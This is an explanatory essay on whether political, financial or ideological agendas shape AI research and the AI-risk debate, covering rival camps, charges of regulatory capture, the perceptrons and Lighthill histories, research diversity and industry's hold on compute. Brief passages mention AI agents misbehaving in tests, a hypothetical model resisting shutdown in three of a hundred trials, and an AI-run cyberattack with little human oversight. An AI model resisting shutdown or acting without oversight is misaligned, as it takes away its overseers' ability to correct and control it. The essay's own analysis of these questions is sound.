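# Whether AI research is shaped by political or ideological agendas, and whether the debate about AI risk is one-sided

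## What is being claimed, and by whom

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. They disagree about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future, and about harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour. People on every side also say that their opponents' research or warnings serve financial, political or ideological interests, and many add that the public hears only one side. The dispute over motives intensified in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Whether an agenda shapes the research and whether the debate is one-sided are separate questions, but people who make these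 accusations tend to treat them as one.

### The camps

Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from that month, divides the people in the debate into factions. It calls the AI safety community "safetyists". These are researchers and groups who work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies today's systems, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him. Another is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues for the claim in its title. Much of this community's money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. The guide lists effective altruists separately because, it says, they fund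 safety research while safetyists do it. The line between the two groups is loose, since the guide places Yudkowsky, a researcher, among the effective altruists.

Accelerationists hold that people should develop AI faster and regulate it little. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that fears of mass unemployment and extinction are overblown. David Sacks, another venture capitalist and Trump's former White House adviser on AI, belongs to a wing that also argues that regulation could let China overtake the United States. Parts of the American right disagree, including Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, who wants to slow AI development.

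The AI ethics community works mainly on harms such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

Yann LeCun fits none of these groups neatly. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. In the interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed recent incidents of misbehaving AI agents on leaky test environments that people had designed badly.

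### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both utopian and catastrophic views of AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that AI is a tool, will remain one for the foreseeable future, and should be governed as one. Researchers invent methods, firms turn them into products, people adopt the products, and organisations slowly reorganise around them, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each of these steps can only happen so fast. Electric dynamos had little effect on measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In their view, AI's benefits and dangers both arise when somebody deploys a system,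 which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. Research might settle the question, as further measurements settled whether an asteroid with a 2% chance of impact would hit the Earth. They want governments to invest in resilience, such as stronger cybersecurity, instead of trying to keep powerful models in few hands.

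Narayanan and Kapoor are not sceptics about what AI can do. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that their framework predicts slow impact even if capabilities improve fast, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. Rapid technical progress therefore does not count against the thesis, but this also makes the thesis hard to test. The original essay did predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless or until there is a discontinuity. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he and Kapoor also accept that an attacker need not wait for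 slow organisations to adopt anything. Slow adoption therefore supports their forecast about jobs, but their case on misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up. By November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were complaining that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would overcome every obstacle.

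The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including its step of calling a risk speculative and then giving it low priority. Astronomers did not ignore the asteroid when its true probability of impact might still have been zero, which supports this objection. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Watters (2026) objects to the word "normal" as rhetoric.

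### The accusations

One charge against the warnings is that they help sell AI by implying it is powerful enough to end the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a version of this charge that doesn't require bad faith. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argues that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer, as investors hand over billions after each prediction of doom. LeCun thinks the warnings have the opposite effect. He told Forlini that those from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because they terrify the public. Marcus and LeCun cannot both be right about the effect, and settling the question would require figures on investment and public opinion.

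Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which firms bend the rules that should restrain them to their own advantage. In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks replied that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that damages start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). LeCun made a narrower accusation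 after Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI carried out with almost no human oversight and a US senator called for tougher rules. He said such companies were using questionable studies to shut out open-source competitors (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*).

Warnings about AI supposedly create demand for expensive rules that rich companies can afford to follow and start-ups cannot. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described this mechanism in 2023, in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, with Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as examples. They also noted that some investors in upstart companies fight regulation and have money at stake too; Sacks and Andreessen are both venture capitalists.

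Another suspicion is that the warnings express a movement's ideology. LeCun says people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism. He points to the marriage of Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

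Reassurance about AI risk can serve a company as well as alarm can, because a company that faces no rules saves money. Industry is therefore accused of buying doubt about the risk. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, uses the term "politicized skepticism" for public doubt that someone voices for an end other than better understanding. The most visible spending is on elections. Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but not give to candidates). Texas Public Radio describes it as backing pro-AI candidates and campaigning against those who want regulation. A charge that money has bought scientists' opinions would need separate evidence about scientists.

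The ethics community objects to talk of extinction because it hides other problems. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) argues at length that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that a story about future machines draws attention away from intellectual property theft, energy use, hidden human labour, lost jobs and the industry's own power. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns there that if regulation is about a fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". The linguist Emily Bender complains in the same article that insiders are believed whether they make promises or give warnings, while critics are put in a "sceptics box".

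Some AI researchers make a complaint similar to Bender's, that their profession shuts out rival views of what AI is. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI researchers have always herded around popular ideas, and they give the decades-long neglect of neural networks as the example. Hinton, now the most prominent insider, spent years outside the consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more.

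People in more than one camp accuse companies of silencing their staff. Gebru's dispute with Google was over a paper about faults in existing systems. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press.

### Steering, withholding and distortion

An agenda can affect research in different ways, which leave different evidence. One way is steering, which influences which questions researchers study without altering any result. Suppose a foundation that fears runaway AI pays for forty doctorates on deceptive AI systems and none on hiring software. All forty theses may be careful and correct, but a legislator looking for evidence ten years later will find plenty on deception and almost nothing on hiring. An investigator can't detect steering from any single paper,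 and so has to compare what funders pay for with what nobody studies.

Withholding means keeping a finding or warning from being published or spoken about. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's medical chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in dialect, and the legal department holds her report until after the product launch. The company's published work would look faultless, so outsiders usually learn about withholding from leaks, former employees or the wording of contracts.

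Distortion means changing what a study reports, or how it is worded, to suit an interest. For example, a laboratory might record that a model resisted shutdown in three of a hundred trials, each time after being told to finish its task at any cost, but announce only that the model resists shutdown. Anyone with the full data could catch this omission. LeCun hints at distortion in his remark about questionable studies, while most of the ethics community's case is about steering.

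### Three senses of "one-sided"

A debate may be one-sided because one view gets more airtime, because the prominent voices do not match expert opinion, or because somebody prevents one side from speaking. Evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others. If four fifths of experts held a view and gave four fifths of the interviews, the coverage would be fair even though one view got most of the airtime. Prominent voices can misrepresent a field even when nobody is silenced, because startling predictions make good television. A company whose contracts stop its engineers from speaking publicly may still get plenty of news coverage through its chief executive.

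Bender's complaint is mainly about airtime. In one survey, 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their top worry. That result bears on whether prominent voices represent the field, although a person can rank a danger second and still fear it. Two of the three Turing laureates are alarmed and LeCun is not, but three people are a poor guide to what thousands of researchers think.

### What a motive proves

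A locksmith who tells you that your lock is weak stands to gain from saying so, but the lock may still be weak. Likewise, whether AI could escape human control depends on the systems and the people who run them, not on Anthropic's revenue or Andreessen's portfolio.

Schneier and Sanders, in their essay for Schneier on Security, invite readers to decode the motives behind each camp's language. Their case against the "doomsayers" includes Elon Musk's reported views on who should have children, and a widely held belief that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded centres for the study of AI safety, has been dismissive about climate change. Both reports could be accurate and the warnings about AI could still be sound. They do better when they cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that the dangers will come gradually enough for people to change course, because this is a claim about AI that evidence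 can count against.

A speaker's motive matters when a listener cannot check the argument and has to rely on the speaker's word. The strength of a warning as evidence then depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. If a witness would warn of it in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it is not, the warning raises the listener's estimate to 50%. If the witness profits from alarm, and would give the warning in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 80% of cases where it is not, the estimate rises only to about 11%. The second warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety. Reassurance from anyone who would lose money by admitting a danger is weaker evidence for the same reason.

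It also gives extra weight to testimony when the speaker has sacrificed something to give it, and Hinton and Coxon both gave up jobs. That suggests they are sincere, but it doesn't show that they have the relevant expertise. Marcus grants that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, can report what people there believe. He doubts that such people know much about how the world works outside their technical field, which they would need to know to predict human extinction.

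### Telling an agenda from a disagreement

Much of the debate can be explained without assuming an agenda. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, thinks highly of AI's abilities but calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people take seriously because of science fiction. In his conversation with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he puts it in the same category as an alien landing. Anyone can dispute that comparison without asking who pays him. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute their disagreement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence could lead to extinction, to clashing worldviews, each with its own vocabulary and way of interpreting evidence. They also reported that the two groups were working on a joint statement of what they agree on.

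Blocked papers would suggest a more serious problem than this if papers with unwelcome results stalled while equally good papers with welcome results were approved. A single refusal is weak evidence, because companies also stop papers for ordinary reasons, such as trade secrets or weak methods.

Private beliefs at odds with public ones would also count as evidence. If executives who warn of extinction told their friends that they did not believe it, the marketing charge would be close to proven. The evidence so far points the other way. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's post and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. (People in the field call such a personal estimate of catastrophe a p(doom).) Marcus, a critic of the companies, accepts that at least some of them mean what they say. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that the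 fear is real, but weaker evidence for Coxon's further claim that leaders play it down in public. The capture charge could still be true even if the fear is sincere, because a company can believe in a danger and still favour the remedy that hurts its rivals.

Results that vary with the funder are harder to interpret. Suppose studies funded by AI companies find models safe more often than studies funded by charities. The companies may have distorted the results by pressuring the authors. They may instead have chosen researchers who already thought the models safe, in which case every author is honest and the difference comes from selection. Comparing the same researchers' findings from before and after the grant would help distinguish these explanations, as would having independent teams rerun the same test on the same model.

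## How the field treats rival approaches and dissenting members

Researchers review each other's work, hire each other's students and compare methods on the same tests. These habits can all favour whichever approach is already ahead, so an idea can disappear from a field without anyone blocking a paper. In AI, opposing approaches have been at this disadvantage at different times. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for a computer to follow. Its rival was the neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers of units, now dominates, and advocates of other methods complain of neglect.

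### How an approach can win without suppression

Suppose nine in ten reviewers work on the dominant approach, and every reviewer recommends 60% of the good papers that use her own approach and 40% of equally good papers that use the other. If a conference sends each paper to three reviewers and accepts it when at least two approve, it will accept 62% of the good papers on the dominant approach and 38% of the rest. Hiring then increases the relative gap. If a university only interviews applicants whose first three submissions were all accepted, 24% of the students on the dominant approach will qualify, against fewer than 6% of the others. The students who get jobs become the next generation of reviewers. A mild preference for familiar work produces this result without anyone trying to suppress the other approach, and most of the reviewers would sincerely deny being biased.

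Benchmarks, shared tests used to compare methods by score, partly correct for this, because a newcomer with a better score is hard to ignore. But whoever designs a benchmark also decides what counts as better. If a benchmark measures only accuracy on a million labelled photographs, a method gets no credit for being able to learn from ten or explain its answers.

Economists have studied similar effects in other technologies, and *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews their work and applies it to AI. A design that gets ahead attracts skills, software and data, which make it more attractive. Users can end up stuck with an inferior design for reasons as accidental as those that made the QWERTY keyboard standard. Individual researchers also gain more by improving the dominant method than by working on an alternative, even though the whole field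 would benefit if somebody kept an alternative alive.

Hardware is another source of advantage. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Engineers developed graphics processors for video games, but these chips do huge numbers of similar calculations at once, which is also what neural networks need. Suppose one method can use half of such a chip's capacity, while another, whose steps must run in sequence, can use only 2%. On the same budget, the first method gets 25 times as much computation. The second would probably look worse even if it made ten times better use of each calculation.

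### The perceptrons dispute

Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University developed the perceptron, the most important early neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The machine multiplies them by the weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold t and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights and the threshold after its mistakes. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting performs a task correctly, the machine will find one in a finite number of steps.

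For some tasks there is no such setting. The function "exclusive or" should give 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. This requires four inequalities to hold at once:

- 0 ≤ t, so that the inputs (0, 0) give 0
- w₁ > t, so that (1, 0) gives 1
- w₂ > t, so that (0, 1) gives 1
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that (1, 1) gives 0

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. But the case (1, 1) requires w₁ + w₂ to be no greater than t, so no choice of weights will work.

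One hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the sum. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the sums for the four cases above are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the output is correct in every case.

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Perceptrons*. The book proved limits on machines in which a layer of fixed detectors, each covering a small part of an image, feeds a single layer of adjustable weights. To tell whether the number of black dots in an image is odd or even, at least one detector has to cover the entire image. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, the detectors have to cover more and more points as the image grows. These results are correct, and they mean that neither task can be done by adding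 up small pieces of local information. Researchers already knew about the more specific problem that a single-layer network can't compute exclusive or, which J. K. Hawkins had used as an example in a 1961 review, and they knew that hidden units would help.

The book proved nothing comparable about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. Their guess was reasonable, since nobody had a reliable way to train such networks, but it was wrong. Researchers later trained them with backpropagation, which adjusts the connections throughout a network to reduce its errors. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block had replied in 1970 that Minsky and Papert were treating a provisional model as the finished one. He added that people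 also can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots.

Much of the work had stopped before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow of Stanford University recalled that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train multilayer networks. It gave up in the mid-1960s and successfully applied its learning rule to antennas. A group at the Stanford Research Institute left the field when funding for its machine ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on, but Marvin Denicoff, then at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. The Navy's grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend millions and had chosen symbolic AI.

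*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996), the fullest study of the dispute, concludes that people came to read *Perceptrons* as showing that neural networks were a dead end because of the position of symbolic AI, which was by then an established institution with its own authorities and its own system for distributing money. In Olazaran's account, neither the book's proofs, which researchers close to the work had read in several ways, nor any single funding decision explains the outcome. Participants rewrote the history again when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

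Some of the evidence does point to an agenda. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that they were motivated partly by a belief that neural networks were wasting funding and research energy. Many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so they could have influenced the departures that came before the book was published. Minsky said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those". Papert (1988) was more ironic, remarking that the standard history had given him a role in a fairy tale. He argued that because AI researchers favored universal answers, they used the book as proof that neural nets were "universally bad".

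The small number of funding agencies mattered more. Most federal support for AI in the United States came from ARPA, later renamed DARPA, and other defence units, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). When funding is this concentrated, a few officials can end a line of research just by losing interest in it. The two camps did share a funder, though. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, Navy money supported Minsky's early work as well as Rosenblatt's.

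More money might not have helped much. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's Navy funding, thought that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. A reader's comment on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues similarly that networks built in hardware twenty years early would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. These hardware limits are a good reason to doubt that Minsky and Papert delayed modern AI by decades, but a weaker reason to think they did no harm, because people could have worked on better training methods with pencil and paper.

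### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Symbolic AI had its own critics. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. He argued that every branch of the field had shown early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but three years later a ten-year-old novice beat the program Simon had written with two colleagues. US agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the clearest failure. He thought these difficulties had a common cause, which was that nobody could program a digital computer to use a vague awareness of context, pick out what is essential and tolerate ambiguity, as people do. He believed progress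 on the harder tasks would need computers of "an entirely different sort".

Paul Armer of RAND had expected Hubert Dreyfus to be an impartial critic and was surprised by his report. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* recounts that Armer delayed the report, then decided that an unwelcome conclusion was not a reason to withhold it. RAND released the report, and it was widely read.

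The reply from MIT was scornful. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) called the philosopher's discussion "irresponsible" and his facts "almost always wrong", and reported with evident pleasure that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of his papers was in press. But the memo, a draft that Papert marked as not for distribution, also makes serious arguments. Papert argued that Dreyfus tended to treat the failure of one algorithm as proof that none could succeed, and that he drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. The hostility came partly from Dreyfus's dissent and partly from his accusation that Simon's group had kept quiet while a myth grew up around its chess program, which Papert thought close to defamation.

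Dreyfus was right about the timetable, since no computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997. Papert was right about the capacity of digital computers, which now translate well and recognise patterns that 1960s programs could not. But they do so by learning from examples, which gives some support to Dreyfus's doubts about explicit rules. Dreyfus has become a hero to some of today's sceptics. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* compares his rediscovery to a conspiracy theory, in which the truth was there all along and the man who told it suffered professionally. He was certainly ridiculed, but he also published again in the *Review of Metaphysics* in 1967, and Papert complained that so many people praised his papers.

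Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to assess AI research. His report, which the council published in 1973, divided the field into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted largely of work on robots. Lighthill saw promise in automation and brain research, despite some failures there, but very little in the bridge.

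*Lighthill 1973 Report* (1973), an archived copy, states in its overview that the purpose of the exercise was to provide an unbiased view. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had given the inquiry "a preliminary steer". Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. His criticism could therefore be sincere and still be what the council expected to hear, without the council having to dictate it.

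AI researchers objected loudly to Lighthill's report. Donald Michie, who led much of the work at Edinburgh, said that Lighthill was unqualified and had worked too fast, without consulting enough specialists abroad. Lighthill billed the council for 39 days of work. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, observed that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. The council printed the report with Michie's reply and comments from others, including the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, who basically agreed with Lighthill.

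British funding for AI then fell, mostly for robotics, and many histories treat Lighthill's report as a major cause of the slump later called an "AI winter". But Lighthill wrote in 1982 that the changes after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Government money returned in the early 1980s, after Japan announced a large computing programme. This was a clear case of a public body steering research, but it decided openly which questions to stop funding, and the researchers who lost funding could reply in print.

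### Whether deep learning crowds out other methods

Klinger and colleagues also tried to test this complaint by measuring the diversity of AI research. They collected 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI. An algorithm then sorted the abstracts into more than 500 topics by grouping words that tend to appear together. The researchers used three measures of diversity. *Balance* is how evenly the papers spread across the topics. *Weitzman diversity* is how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each has. *Rao-Stirling diversity* combines the two. In a field with 98 papers on deep learning and one each on logic and evolution, balance would be very poor, but Weitzman diversity could still be high because the three topics differ from one another.

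Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread, and stopped rising from 2017. Weitzman diversity levelled off at a different time. The general pattern held when Klinger and colleagues changed the algorithm and when they sampled the same number of papers from each year. The result is mostly a plateau with some signs of decline, so "narrowing" is a strong word for it. The field was also growing very fast, and 60% of the AI papers were from after 2018. Even if minority topics only kept their share of the total, more work was being done on them than before, and Klinger and colleagues accept that their measures may not capture this.

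They found a clearer difference between companies and everyone else. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author were less diverse on every measure. Companies favoured language, vision, recommendation systems and advertising over health, law and ethics. But the difference weakened when they compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published. Fifteen of their eighteen estimates still showed companies as narrower, but only five were statistically significant. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide.

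Company papers received an average of 26 citations, against 14 for the others, and still received about twice as many after an adjustment for topic. This is consistent with companies steering the field in their direction, but their papers could also be cited more because companies hire the best researchers or have more computing power. Klinger and colleagues say that their analysis is descriptive and cannot establish cause. They add that some diversity may be dysfunctional, for instance when academics keep using old methods because they lack the skills or equipment for better ones. Their data end two years before ChatGPT, so they don't show how the field has changed since its release.

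*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's idea about hardware to the transformer, the network design behind most chatbots. As chips become more specialised for transformers, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model gradually refines a whole passage instead of writing it one word at a time. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful. It argues that researchers can influence the hardware too, because writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available helps create a market for them. A senior professor or a large laboratory could do this, but a doctoral student who needs three publications can't easily wait for the chips to become widely available.

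Defenders of deep learning reply that it won because it works. Klinger and colleagues cited evidence that deep learning systems generalise poorly beyond their training data. Since then, in 2025 and 2026, such systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. These results make the defenders' reply much stronger, and it is no longer plausible that fashion alone keeps deep learning dominant.

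But results can't show what another method would have achieved with the same money and chips. Supporters of symbolic AI could also have pointed to results in 1969. Ordinary programs easily solved the two problems that perceptrons could not, and anyone who judged by results would have dropped neural networks, as most people did. Deep learning's lead today is far broader, covering a huge range of tasks rather than two puzzles chosen by its critics, but the same caution applies to judging an approach that few people have tried to develop.

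Older methods also remain in use. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with traditional tree search, and mathematicians check many AI-written proofs with software from the symbolic tradition. Many people in the field also doubt the dominant approach. In a 2025 survey by the AAAI, a leading scientific society for AI, most respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. But even when many researchers are sympathetic to an alternative, they can lack the chips needed to show that it works.

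### The claim that the field enforces left-leaning politics

A separate complaint, that AI research has a political orthodoxy, concerns what researchers may believe rather than which methods they use. It came to a head in 2020 at NeurIPS, the leading conference on machine learning. For the first time, the organisers required most papers to include a statement of "broader impacts", meaning the work's possible effects on society, and made papers subject to ethics review.

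Pedro Domingos, a computer science professor known for his book *The Master Algorithm*, objected that the statements were an ideological filter, according to the description of a podcast interview, Metacast's *Pedro Domingos*. In *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), he argued more broadly that algorithms are "mathematically incapable of bias" and that militant liberals want to take back control of decisions from them.

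Domingos's premise is wrong as stated. A program that learns from a company's past hiring decisions will learn to imitate any prejudice in them, even though it has no political views. Klinger and colleagues treat this as an ordinary technical weakness of systems that learn from large, unfiltered datasets. This weakness is also the main substantive answer to Domingos, because someone has to look for the harm, and the people who built the system are well placed to do it.

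His worry about a filter deserves more respect. Suppose a researcher improves face recognition and honestly writes that its use by the police will make cities safer. A reviewer who thinks such use is oppressive might mark the paper down, perhaps without realising why. The requirement gives reviewers an opening for political judgement that they didn't have when papers contained only methods and results. The rule's existence doesn't show that reviewers use this opening, but someone could test whether they do by attaching statements with opposite politics to the same papers and comparing the scores. People who didn't object to the rule's aims also had doubts, and some warned that it would need substantial effort to be effective.

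In the same Spectator article, Domingos writes that he received insults, taunts and threats after posting a few tweets questioning the changes. He says a professor who was also a company's director of research published a long list of people to "cancel" because they had followed Domingos or liked one of his tweets. His university issued a statement disavowing his views. By his account, his critics kept changing the subject and took his argument against politicising AI as a denial that any ethical concern is valid. In a later essay quoted in Mind Matters (2021), he adds that one critic urged NeurIPS to ban him and his department to expunge him.

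All of this comes from Domingos, who is a party to the dispute and has good reason to portray his opponents badly. He is unlikely to have invented the public acts he describes, such as the list and the university's statement, because others could check them. If his account is accurate, colleagues tried to punish people for their opinions, and such a list could frighten a junior researcher far more than a famous professor.

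Domingos's experience shows that at least one dissenter met organised hostility, but not that he was excluded. Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021), the later essay, presents the affair as proof that such campaigns can be resisted. In it, Domingos tells readers in his position that unless they lose a job or suffer something equivalent, "these are all just words". His experience can't show how many others kept quiet, or whether any lost a post or a publication because of conservative views. Those facts would be needed to treat the complaint as evidence of enforcement rather than as an anecdote.

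Two better-known cases involve people whose views were not conservative. Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute with her employer rather than with the research community. Rosenblatt, according to Yovits, never received a US security clearance because he had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War, though the Navy still found a way to fund the perceptron.

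## Company funding and computing power

Neural networks prevailed partly because computers became fast enough to train them, and companies now own most of the largest computers. A company can therefore influence research long before anyone submits a paper, by choosing whom to hire or fund, who may use its computers and data, and how much to reveal about its own systems.

### Who pays, and who owns the computers

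*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, presents the best-known figures, which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. In 2021 companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion. These totals are not really comparable, since the first covers AI investment in general and the others are two public budgets. DeepMind, Google's research subsidiary, is a fairer comparison. Google's parent company spent $1.5 billion on it in 2019, as much as those US agencies together allocated two years later. Private investment in American AI is now $285.9 billion, according to Quartz, citing Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

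AI researchers and computing power have also shifted toward industry. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones, measured by the number of adjustable values in each model. Academic demand for graphics processors on Canada's national research computing network grew 25-fold from 2013, and the network could meet only a fifth of it. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. They have kept their lead, as Stanford HAI attributes over 90% of "notable" models, a broader category, to industry.

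In many sciences, universities do most of the basic research and companies apply it. In Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson write that a few companies have begun to erase this division. They argue that AI has no boundary between basic and applied research, because the same models serve both purposes. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and companies were using it in products almost at once.

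### Questions that become too expensive

Suppose a doctoral student suspects that a certain kind of text in the training data makes chatbots flatter their users. The direct test is to train a large model twice, once with that text and once without, but her university can't afford to do it even once. She can run the test on a small model and hope the result carries over, or she can question a finished chatbot and guess at the cause. Either project may produce a good paper. But universities' lack of computing power steers research away from how training data affects large models, even if nobody forbids the work or intends this effect. The people best placed to fill the gap work for the companies.

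Developers have also become more secretive. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent. United Nations University reports that developers no longer disclose details such as dataset size and training time for several of the largest systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University. Commercial rivalry, rather than a wish to avoid criticism, could explain most of this secrecy, but outside researchers still lose the information.

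Some important questions can still be studied cheaply. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition. This work required access to the finished products but did not require a data centre.

### When the regulated companies hold the data

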